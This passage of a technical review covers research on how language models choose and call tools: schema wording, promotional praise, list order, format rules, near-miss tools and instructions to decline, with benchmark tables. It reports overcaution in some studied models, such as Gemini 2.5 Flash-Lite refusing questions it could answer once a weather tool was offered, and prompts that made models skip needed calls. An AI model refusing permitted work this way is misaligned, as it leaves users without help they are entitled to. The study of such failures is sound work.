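The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time even without praise, and 80% of the time with it. When the request was to email 120 people and the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, nano chose the wrong tool in only 20% of trials with praise. One difference is that the email limits use the same unit as the request, while the file limits require the model to compare megabytes with gigabytes. Wang noticed this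 pattern only after seeing the data, and it covers just six applications, but stating a limit in the unit that users will mention takes no extra effort.

Putting limits in separate labelled fields also helped nano. When the inadequate tool was praised, nano chose the right tool in 49% of trials with the limits in prose, 75% with the limits in fields beside the sales text, and 88% with the sales text removed. Without praise, it already chose correctly in 84% of trials with the limits in prose, so the fields mainly reduced the effect of the praise. The fields alone made no difference for mini, which improved only when the sales text was removed.

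*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The study compared the features of 50 real tools with how often models chose them, and found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. The best predictor was how closely the description's meaning matched the request. The two findings are compatible if real descriptions seldom differ much in how promotional they are, since a feature that hardly varies cannot explain much. Fifty tools is also a small sample for detecting anything but a strong effect. The experiments with added praise show what could happen if providers started competing to have models choose their tools, but are perhaps less informative about typical tool lists today.

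### Names and order

Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. To measure how uneven the choices were, they used

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $P_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$, or to position $i$ in the list, and $K$ is the number of tools. The result is 0 if all five get equal shares and 0.8 if one gets every call. It also equals the fraction of calls that would have to go elsewhere to make the shares equal.

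| Model | Preference for particular tools | Preference for particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Position in the list affected a model's choice mainly in groups where the model had no clear favourite.

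To find out which part of the schema produced the favourites, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parts separately and measured how far each model's shares moved from those it had produced with the intact schemas. They used the same formula, with the original shares in place of equal ones, so the result can run from 0 to 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, moved the shares by 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping it with the least popular tool's description moved them by 0.34. Random names had a smaller and more erratic effect, and scrambled parameter descriptions had the smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's shares moved less overall but were also more sensitive to descriptions than to names or parameters. The experiment only measured choices between tools that all fit the request. It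 did not score the arguments, which scrambled parameter descriptions might harm much more.

Sneh and colleagues found that models chose two tools at very different rates when the tools were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2. They suspect that the models read the number as a ranking. A developer who numbers the old and new versions of a tool and keeps both in the list may unintentionally give the same hint.

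Tool order has a large effect, but its direction depends on the model. In Wang's trials with identical descriptions, both GPT-5.4 models called the tool listed first about 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two tools with neutral descriptions 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano also switched to the second tool when a numeric limit in prose appeared beside praise. No fixed order would therefore suit every model, and Wang recommends shuffling the list. Order had no effect on nano when only one tool covered the region the user asked about. Tool order is mainly a problem for catalogues with many similar tools, and an application with a single weather tool can ignore it.

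Blankenstein and colleagues tested another remedy, in which a small model, Qwen3-14B, selects the tools that can handle the request and a program then picks one of them at random. Of the tools the model selected, 99.6% were suitable, and it found 89% of all suitable tools. This method spreads use more evenly among the tools, which is fair to their providers. It makes less sense for a developer who knows that one tool is better and could simply remove the others.

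### Format rules in parameter descriptions

Parameter descriptions specify how a model should write the values once it has chosen a tool. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested how well models follow these descriptions. Each of the 750 cases in the benchmark, IFEval-FC, contains one function with a format rule in the description of one parameter, and a request that does not mention the rule. A program checks whether the value follows the rule, so the score does not depend on judgement.

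In an invented case of the same kind, a caller reports that hail broke two windows, the porch light and a windscreen, and the model must log the damage.

```
PARAMETER
"notes": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "What the caller reports. Must not contain commas."
}

PASSES
{"notes": "Hail broke two windows and the porch light and a windscreen"}

FAILS
{"notes": "Hail broke two windows, the porch light and a windscreen"}
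```

The second call names the right function and loses no information, so most benchmarks would count it as correct. The table gives the percentage of values that followed the rule, as an equally weighted average over all 15 kinds of rule in the final test and for four of them.

| Model | All rules | Number of commas | Number of words | Value in JSON | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 80 | 82 | 78 | 0 | 98 |
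| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 78 | 56 | 82 | 58 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 72 | 78 | 96 | 68 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 52 | 94 | 68 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66 | 44 | 64 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 42 | 90 | 14 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 53 | 12 | 54 | 30 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 28 | 72 | 40 | 76 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | 42 | 28 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 36 | 14 | 0 | 62 | 10 |

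Reasoning seems to help most with rules that involve counting characters. With reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 26 points on both the comma rules and the rules about how often a given letter appears, but its average over all rules rose by only 5. On the letter rules, o4-mini scored 86% and GPT-5, which hardly reasoned in this test, scored 36%.

Some of the low scores probably have causes other than carelessness. Oddly, o4-mini obeyed nearly every spacing rule but never produced a valid JSON value. An argument that contains JSON needs two layers of quoting and escaping, much like the scripts inside JSON calls that GPT-4.1 and others broke. The model may have mixed up these layers, or the software that handled the call may have parsed the value before it was checked.

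The scores are also low by design, because Skripko dropped rules that modern models nearly always follow, such as writing everything in capitals, and cases that the models found easy. None of the rules concerns dates, although Skripko gives date formats as a reason for the benchmark and real schemas often require them. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that one call in five from o4-mini would have a malformed date.

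Many of these rules are better applied by the harness than stated in the schema, because code can reliably remove commas, add quotation marks or capitalize letters. A rule in the description is more useful where only the model can do the work, such as writing a note in a particular language or fitting a summary into 20 words.

Skripko also had to add a system message that told the models to call a function "no matter what" and never ask for clarification, because recent Claude models often asked the user about a detail instead of making the call. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows a format when it is told to always call a function.

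### Reworded requests and related tools

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested how rewording requests and adding tools to the list affect function calling. The researchers took 200 single-turn items from BFCL and changed one thing at a time. For the first test, they used Llama 3.1 70B to reword the requests. One of them checked 50 of the reworded requests by hand and found no change in meaning.

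The second test kept the original request and added tools for similar requests. In one item, the user asks for the most points a player has scored in a single NBA game. The added tools include one for the most points in a career and one for historical records. Language models wrote the new schemas in the style of the old ones, and a filter removed any that duplicated the original tool. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6. The table gives the percentage of calls that BFCL's syntax check marked correct.

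| Model | Original | Reworded request | Related tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku because its published scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's and do not match the percentage losses printed beside them.

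Rewording requests lowers scores far more than adding tools does, but mostly because of how calls are scored. For example, one request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reference answer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When the request is reworded to use "Miami,FL", models write "Miami, FL" and fail because it is not on the list. A call with only "FL" would have passed, even though it is much less useful to a weather service.

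Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched values, and they attribute most of the failures to the evaluation. Llama 3.1 70B failed 17.5% of the reworded items. If 70% to 90% of those failures were mismatched values, between 2% and 5% of the items failed for other reasons, compared with a total failure rate of 3.5% before the rewording. The 14-point drop therefore does not measure how sensitive the models are to rewording. They may still be sensitive to it, since some of the mismatched values may be real mistakes.

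Adding tools lowered scores by 1 to 7.5 points, and the models made more real errors in this test. They chose the wrong function, made two calls instead of one, or filled in the right function's parameters incorrectly. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell the least, and that of Granite, the smallest open-weight model, fell the most. Even here, strict scoring may explain part of the drop. For example, when a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, a model with the longer list called a function that returns the whole league table instead of the one that returns a single team's rank. BFCL counts this as an error, although the model could find the correct answer in the table.

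These eight models lost an average of 3.5 points with about three related tools per item. In the study by Patel and colleagues, filling the list with unrelated tools until it held 128 schemas lowered scores for JSON calls by about 2 points. The models and items differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few overlapping tools are a bigger concern for developers than many unrelated ones.

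### Descriptions on public servers

Developers increasingly use tools from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and these tools come with descriptions that someone else wrote. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had a language model check the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 such servers. The model found at least one flaw in 97.1% of the descriptions. The rubric is demanding, since it counts a description as flawed if it omits the tool's limitations. More worryingly, 56% did not state clearly what the tool was for. Official servers run by companies had the same kinds of flaws as those run by volunteers.

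Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared tool descriptions with the code on 10,831 servers. They counted 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, often generic ones such as `get_data`. In 3,449 cases, the description gave a parameter a meaning that did not match the code, and in 3,093 it omitted what the tool returns. A language model did much of the sorting, so these counts may be inexact.

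Better descriptions help models complete tasks, but they also lead agents to take more steps. Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the flawed descriptions to include everything on their rubric, then ran agents on a benchmark of realistic tasks. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points. However, the agents took 67% more steps, and they did worse in one in six combinations of model and subject area. Perhaps a fuller description shows an agent more uses for a tool, including some that the task doesn't need.

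Hasan and colleagues tested versions of the new descriptions with individual parts left out. Several of these shorter versions performed about as well as the full text, though no one combination of parts was best for every model and subject. Removing the usage examples never made a statistically detectable difference. An example may still help with a parameter that has an unusual structure, a benefit that an average over many ordinary tools would not show.

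Wang, Li and colleagues measured how GPT-4o mini selects tools, replacing all the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could guide the choice. Tools whose descriptions explained clearly what they did and when to use them got 17.8% of the calls, compared with 6.2% for tools with poor explanations. Descriptions written for accuracy gained 8.8 points and complete ones gained 5.9. The gain for accuracy probably came from the detail about parameters that such descriptions contain, because the model cannot see the code and so cannot tell an accurate description from a confident one.

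A tool whose description met all their standards got 72% of the calls when it competed with four equivalent tools. That is within the range that Sneh and colleagues, testing other models, reached with four sentences of empty promotion. A high selection rate is therefore poor evidence that a description is good.

Long schemas and descriptions also cause problems. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing MCP software puts full schemas and tool outputs into the context window, leaving less space for the user's request and the model's reasoning. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), developers complain of tools that fail because their descriptions are too long, and of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which are instructions for MCP tools. Lei and colleagues put 220 tools into a single prompt, at about 200 tokens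 each. At that rate, the 30,000 tools that Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports for the automation company Zapier would need about six million tokens. A catalogue of that size requires a search step to pick a few tools before the model sees any of them, and the search also relies on the descriptions.

### One poor schema, rewritten

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem of vague parameters with a real Yahoo Finance server. Its description instructed the model to use either a period or "start and end", but didn't define start and end as parameters or give their format. In their account, an agent that needed prices from around one month kept requesting several years of data. When a modified copy of the server named the parameters `start_date` and `end_date` and gave their format, the agent requested only the dates it needed. They report no measurements for this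 case.

The weather tool below has the same fault and several others.

```
{
  "name": "get_data",
  "description": "The world's best weather tool, loved by
    developers everywhere! Gets past weather. Use period, or
    start and end. Handles up to a quarter of a year.
    Example: get_data(place='Paris', period='max')",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "place": {"type": "string"},
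      "period": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

Asked how much it rained in Boston in the first week of March, a model could only guess at a period. A better version would be:

```
{
  "name": "get_past_weather",
  "description": "Returns daily weather for one city between two
    past dates. Use it for questions about past weather, not for
    present conditions or forecasts.
    Coverage: United States only.
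    Longest range: 90 days.
    Returns: a list of records with date, high_c, low_c, rain_mm.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and state, such as Boston, MA"
      },
      "start_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "First day, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "end_date": {
        "type": "string",
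        "description": "Last day, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "start_date", "end_date"]
  }
}
```

| Change | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| A specific name | Wang, Li and colleagues found thousands of repeated names, though Blankenstein and colleagues found that names sway a choice less than descriptions do |
| No praise | In the tests by Wang, praise drew models to tools that could not do the job |
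| Purpose, and when to use the tool | This had the largest effect on selection in the tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, and it separates the tool from related ones like those that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added |
| Limits on labelled lines, in days | Wang found that fields protected one model from praise, and that limits in an unfamiliar unit went with more errors |
| Two defined date parameters | Hasan and colleagues describe an agent that fetched years of data without them |
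| No usage example | Hasan and colleagues found no measurable loss from leaving examples out |
| The fields of the result | Two of Rai's three models did much worse at writing scripts without this information |

The date format needs more support from the harness than the other changes do. The models in Skripko's test often broke rules of this kind, and if a user writes "10th December 2022", the model may copy that format. The harness can convert the date before the call runs, or return an error that names the expected format.

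## Experiments on declining when no tool fits

A clear schema helps only if one of the listed tools fits the job. If none fits, or if the model doesn't need a tool, it should reply in ordinary text, and what it should say depends on why it isn't calling a tool.

| Situation | Why a call is no use | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks where Boston is | The model knows the answer | Answer directly |
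| The user asks if it will rain in Boston on Saturday | The tool gives no forecasts | Say that no tool fits |
| The user asks what the weather is like | The city is missing | Ask which city |
| The user asks about Boston, but the weather service is down | The tool fits but cannot deliver | Say that the task cannot be done |

All four responses would pass BFCL's irrelevance check, but users would notice the difference. If a model has no way to get a forecast but replies with a question about which city, the user supplies the city and still gets no help.

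The last situation has been studied the least. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes itself as the first benchmark for agents that must stop because of the state of the system they work in. It cites poor results on two earlier benchmarks. In ToolBeHonest, frontier models scored only 37% to 45% on recognising unsolvable tasks, and in Noisy-ToolBench, agents made up missing arguments instead of asking for them.

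### When2Call

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested which kind of response models prefer. Each question comes with four ready-made responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model cannot answer. The direct answer is always wrong because the benchmark includes only questions that need live data, a database or specialised software. The benchmark does not distinguish between a missing tool and an impossible task.

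The researchers started with user-contributed questions from BFCL and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, create up to three items from each. One item kept the question unchanged, so the right response was to call a tool. Another left out the value of a required parameter, so the right response was to ask for it. For the third, Mixtral wrote a related question that the tools could not answer. For example, an assistant that can look up student records might be asked about the students' grades. The test has 3,652 items, including 258 with no tools. The researchers checked 50 of the unanswerable questions by hand and found flaws in nine, so some of the marks may be unfair.

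Instead of having the open-weight models write responses, Ross and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the four texts and took the most probable as its choice. The counts for five models are below, sorted by whether a tool call was needed.

| Model | Call due: made | Call due: missed | No call due: called anyway | No call due: did not call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,287 | 5 | 2,039 | 318 |
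| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1,116 | 179 | 843 | 1,514 |
| xLAM 7B | 756 | 539 | 646 | 1,711 |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 1,261 | 34 | 1,275 | 1,082 |
| Minitron 8B, also trained on When2Call examples | 992 | 303 | 365 | 1,992 |

Measuring only missed calls or only needless ones can be misleading. Llama made over 99% of the calls it should have, but it also called a tool in 87% of the cases where it should not have, so it hardly distinguished between the two. xLAM made 197 fewer needless calls than Qwen but missed 360 more of the calls that users needed. *ToolFailBench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both skipped calls, on 750 tasks, and unnecessary calls, on another 250.

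Ross and colleagues conclude that their preference training balances the two kinds of error, since the 8B model's score on BFCL items that need a call did not fall. But on their own test, the trained model missed nine times as many calls as the untrained one. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this increase, because the model saw similarly phrased refusals in training and probably assigned a higher probability to the ready-made refusals as a result. When the model wrote its own answers and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, its overall score was much higher than on the multiple-choice version.

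Even the full table does not show what kind of response a model gave. Qwen 2.5 72B made no tool call on 1,514 items, but gave the right kind of response on only 740 of them. Of the 1,295 questions that it could not answer with its tools, 56 received a response stating this and 599 received a request for more details.

On 300 of the questions, answered in free text, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave the right kind of response 64%, 61% and 54% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did best, although it scored only 35.6% on BFCL's irrelevance check, where the other two scored over 80%. Ross and colleagues think the two tests measure different skills, because the irrelevant tools in BFCL often have nothing to do with the question. These models are old, but *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 also makes needless calls and misses useful ones.

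### Tools that nearly fit

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) reported irrelevance detection scores for a range of recent models. Top models averaged 80.2% and open-weight models averaged 62.5%, so the open-weight models called an irrelevant tool 37.5% of the time. The averages leave out missed calls and give little information about which tools lead to the wrong calls.

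*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined three fine-tuned models that each made between 6 and 17 needless calls on 240 BFCL irrelevance items. The offered tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request, which may have prompted the calls. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, trace many such errors to what they call structural alignment bias. A model tends to call a tool when the details of the request fit its parameters, even if the tool does something else. In their example, a user wants to know if the game *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool checks for sales on Nintendo Switch games and has two parameters, a game title and a region. The request supplies exactly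 one value for each, so the model can easily write a complete call:

```
{"name": "check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale",
 "arguments": {"game_title": "Spider-Man: Miles Morales",
               "region": "Canada"}}
```

This call would pass any schema check, but it looks up the wrong console. The only sign of a problem is the word "PlayStation", which has no corresponding parameter. If the tool had a parameter for including add-on content instead of one for the region, "Canadian" would have no corresponding parameter either, and the request would give no value for the new one.

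Liu and colleagues built a test set, SABEval, out of such cases. They wrote 101 tool templates, each with a blank for the type of thing the tool handles. A template for finding an athlete's profile can become a basketball, soccer or cricket tool with the same parameters. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with a different tool from the same template, so a question about a basketball player might come with only the soccer tool. The model should decline to call the tool in all 5,050 pairs. To save time, the researchers counted a wrong call whenever the model's most probable first token was the one that opens a call.

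When the tools were chosen at random, as in most earlier tests, none of the five models called one in more than 0.16% of cases. On SABEval, Watt-Tool-8B made a call in 10.5% of cases, and ToolACE-2.5-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 did so in 34% to 42%. The rate rose with each matching detail the researchers added to the request and the tool, reaching 90.4% for Qwen3-14B with four extra details.

To test whether the fit itself causes the calls, Liu and colleagues changed one parameter and left the request alone, using the version of the test with one extra detail. Replacing a parameter with one that the request did not mention cut Qwen3-8B's rate of needless calls from 53.4% to 23.2%. Removing a parameter had nearly the same effect, while adding one that the request could not fill only lowered the rate to 46.2%. They also checked whether the models were just responding to similar wording. Moving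 values from the request into the tool's description made the two texts more alike, but the models made fewer calls because there were fewer parameters to fill.

Larger models were not clearly safer, since Qwen3-32B had the highest error rate of the four Qwen3 sizes tested. Letting the 14B model reason first cut its error rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a small sample. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), however, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.2% to 56.8% on a different test when only a distracting tool was available. The two tests count errors differently, so it is unclear how far reasoning helps. Neither these models nor the one-tool lists resemble a large commercial assistant, but the risk is realistic because companies often give the same parameters to tools for different products or regions.

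### What happens inside the model

Liu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the bias. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each connection between positions, the researchers estimated how much switching it off would change

$$m = \log P(w_{\text{tool}}) - \max_{w \in R} \log P(w)$$

where $w_{\text{tool}}$ is the token that opens a call and $R$ is a set of tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I" or "The". A positive $m$ means that the model favours a call. The researchers repeated the estimates on altered items, in which either the parameters no longer fitted or the tool was the right one. Comparing the two sets of estimates let them pick out the connections that respond to the fit of the details and those that respond to the tool's purpose.

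They found two competing groups. One checks the tool's purpose and makes refusal more likely, while the other matches details to parameters and makes a call more likely. When a model made a wrong call, the purpose-checking group was weaker and the matching group stronger than when the model refused.

These connections matter for prompt design because they lead back to specific instructions in the prompt. In the Qwen3 models, the matching group draws heavily on the output-format rule. Liu and colleagues suspect that too much attention to this rule encourages needless calls. In ToolACE, the purpose-checking group draws on the instruction to point out when no function is usable. Rewording either passage would directly test its influence, but the researchers changed the attention weights instead.

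Their remedy multiplies the weights of the purpose-checking group by up to 1.5 and those of the matching group by as little as 0.5. On tools they had not used to find the connections, it reduced needless calls by an average of 46 percentage points. On ACEBench, a benchmark with suitable tools, scores rose or fell by at most 4 points. The method cannot be applied to closed models because it requires access to a model's internal workings.

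### When an unneeded tool stops a model from answering

A model can also avoid an unnecessary tool call and still fail to help the user. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models on 500 questions that they could answer from memory, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject area. For example, a question about which planet is closest to the Sun came with a tool for looking up astronomical data. The researchers did not tell the models whether to use the tool. Another model judged the answers. The figures are percentages of the 500 questions.

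| Model | Right answers, no tool | Right answers, unneeded tool on offer | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |

Overall, right answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The cause varied by model. Llama usually called the tool, which could not give it the answer. Flash-Lite rarely called it but refused to answer. With no tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. When offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. An irrelevance check would give Flash-Lite about 92% for these responses, although the model answered fewer than one question in four. Grok called the tool fairly often, but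 this only added time and expense, since it still answered every question correctly.

Results also varied by subject. When offered a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models do worst when the tool's function is closest to the question. Their results for measurement do not fit this well. A unit converter is very close to a question such as how many metres are in a kilometre, yet the median for measurement was 91%, the highest of all ten subjects. However, the converter can answer such a question, so a needless call does less harm.

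With a successful tool call earlier in the conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but lost another 232 that they had kept until then. Each question ran only once in each condition, so some of these changes must be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues found a smaller loss on school-level maths problems. For each model, they selected the problems it solved at least half the time without tools, then made tools available but optional. The top models' average score fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. Some of this drop would have occurred anyway, because the researchers used the same attempts to select the problems and to set the baseline, and a lucky score tends to fall on a second try. They attribute the drop to the extra text that tool calls add to the conversation. But GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making only one call for every ten problems,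 so calls alone could explain its loss only if more than 40% of the answers they affected became wrong as a result. As with Flash-Lite, the mere presence of a tool may have caused some of the loss.

### Adding an instruction to decline

Few studies test the instruction to decline on its own, and even fewer report both needless and missed calls. Liu and colleagues come closest, adding one sentence to the end of each model's system prompt: "If none of the tools can be used, point it out." The table shows how often the models made a needless call on part of SABEval and how often they made the right call on ACEBench tasks that needed one.

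| Model | Needless calls, default prompt (%) | Needless calls, sentence added (%) | Right calls, default prompt (%) | Right calls, sentence added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 27.1 | 65 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 19.9 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4 | 24.3 | 68 | 70 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0 | 39.1 | 90 | 87 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7 | 8.6 | 84 | 83 |

For the Qwen3 models, the sentence removed between a quarter and two fifths of the needless calls with no visible harm. It did not help the other two models, but their default prompts already contained nearly the same sentence. The researchers only tried adding the sentence, not taking it out, so we don't know whether it was already helping those models. The ACEBench score combines missed calls with calls that have wrong arguments, so a small rise in missed calls could go unnoticed.

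Qwen3-8B's rate of needless tool calls rose from 30.4% to 63.7% when the prompt included an example of a correct refusal, consisting of a full tool definition, a request that did not suit the tool, and the refusal. A plain-language summary of the same example made no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complete example drew even more attention to the tool's structure.

*The Reasoning Trap* tested a stricter instruction on a 7B model that had learned to reason and use tools through reinforcement learning: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The model's error rate with no tool available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%, and its score on ordinary tool tasks hardly changed. The effect may have been weak partly because the instruction bans something without suggesting an alternative. The model's training was probably a bigger reason, since its error rate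 was 34.8% before that training.

Paturi and colleagues wrote an instruction for the opposite problem, in which a model refuses questions it could answer. The instruction has four sentences, although they call it a single sentence. It tells the model that tools are optional and do not limit what it may answer, and that it should call a tool only when the question requires it and otherwise answer from its own knowledge. They also tested whether the models still called the tool for questions that needed it.

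| Model | Right answers with unneeded tool, default (%) | With instruction (%) | Needed tool called, default (%) | With instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 64.4 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 89.8 |
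| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

The instruction helped the four models that had the problem but harmed the two that did not. On 500 questions that needed the tool, skipped calls rose from 28 to 138 for GPT-OSS 20B and from 2 to 51 for Grok. Developers should therefore test a model for the problem before adding the instruction. The published results with the instruction cover only answers and missed calls, not needless calls.

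### Instructions to call less often

Related instructions tell models to make fewer tool calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tried several wordings on six Qwen3 and Llama models. The tool fits all 2,250 of their tasks, but the model may not need it. The tasks range from easy ones, such as adding 20 and 20, to hard ones, such as multiplying numbers in the billions or looking up invented facts. The table shows the average change from a prompt with no advice about tools.

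| Advice in the prompt | Easy: calls per task | Easy: accuracy (points) | Hard: calls per task | Hard: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| Tools are expensive, so use them sparingly | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| Do not use any tools | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 |

The mildest wording, which developers would be most likely to write, had almost no effect, while the stronger wordings removed many necessary calls. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompts reduce calls indiscriminately, but their averages combine models that responded very differently. When told that tools were expensive, Qwen3-14B made 54% fewer calls and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Qwen3-32B made 20% fewer calls and its accuracy fell by less than one point, while Llama 3.3 70B made 22% fewer and its accuracy rose by one point. Some of the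 calls on easy tasks were also necessary, since the models could solve only about 69% of those tasks without a tool.

Asking the models to first consider whether they needed a tool was riskier. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it would call a tool but never wrote a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

The models' internal activations were a better guide to whether they would need the tool than their written reasoning. A simple classifier that read the activations before the model started its reply was right 85% to 89% of the time. Sun and colleagues used its prediction to write the first sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and let the model continue. On average, this removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, though Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10 points. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also works on the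 activations, with separate detectors and corrections for needless and missed calls. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that the same model can call tools too often in one setting and too rarely in another, which a fixed instruction cannot correct.

Most developers can only change the prompt. The Boston prompt told the model to answer in plain words if the tool could not help, which does not distinguish between answering and admitting that it has no suitable tool. A fuller version would give each situation its own line:

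```
WHEN TO USE THE TOOL, AND WHEN NOT TO
For present conditions in a named city, always use the tool.
If you can answer without live data, answer directly. Having a
weather tool does not limit the subjects you may discuss.
If the question needs something the tool does not provide, such
as a forecast, say so and do not call it.
If the city is missing, ask for it.
If the tool returns an error, say that you could not get the
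weather. Do not guess.
```

None of these studies tested a clause that addresses each situation separately. A developer who adopts one should count needless calls, missed calls and wrong refusals before and after the change. The test requests should include some that clearly fit the tool, some that clearly don't, and some that nearly do. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), adding such near misses to the training data raised a fine-tuned model's irrelevance detection from 75.0% to 89.6%.

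## Experiments that reword the same prompt

Developers usually test only one phrasing of an instruction about when to decline a tool call. If another phrasing with the same meaning gives a different result, the test has measured the effect of the phrasing as well as the instruction. Most benchmarks have the same problem because they give every model a single wording of each question.

Before their runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, wrote down a prediction that tools would halve the effect of prompt wording on every comparison between two models. They expected this because a program that counts atoms, for example, returns the same number however the user phrases the question. But tools made many comparisons less stable, mostly because some models called the tool under one wording and not under another.

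### Five wordings, with and without tools

The experiments used six open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Questions about molecules, graphs (networks of nodes and edges) and musical scores were multiple choice with four options, while those about financial tables and mathematics required a numerical answer. One of the tools for molecules and for graphs always returns the answer, but the tools for tables and mathematics return values that the model still has to combine.

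Each domain had five wordings, none of which mentions tools. For molecules they differ as follows, apart from small changes in the introductory text.

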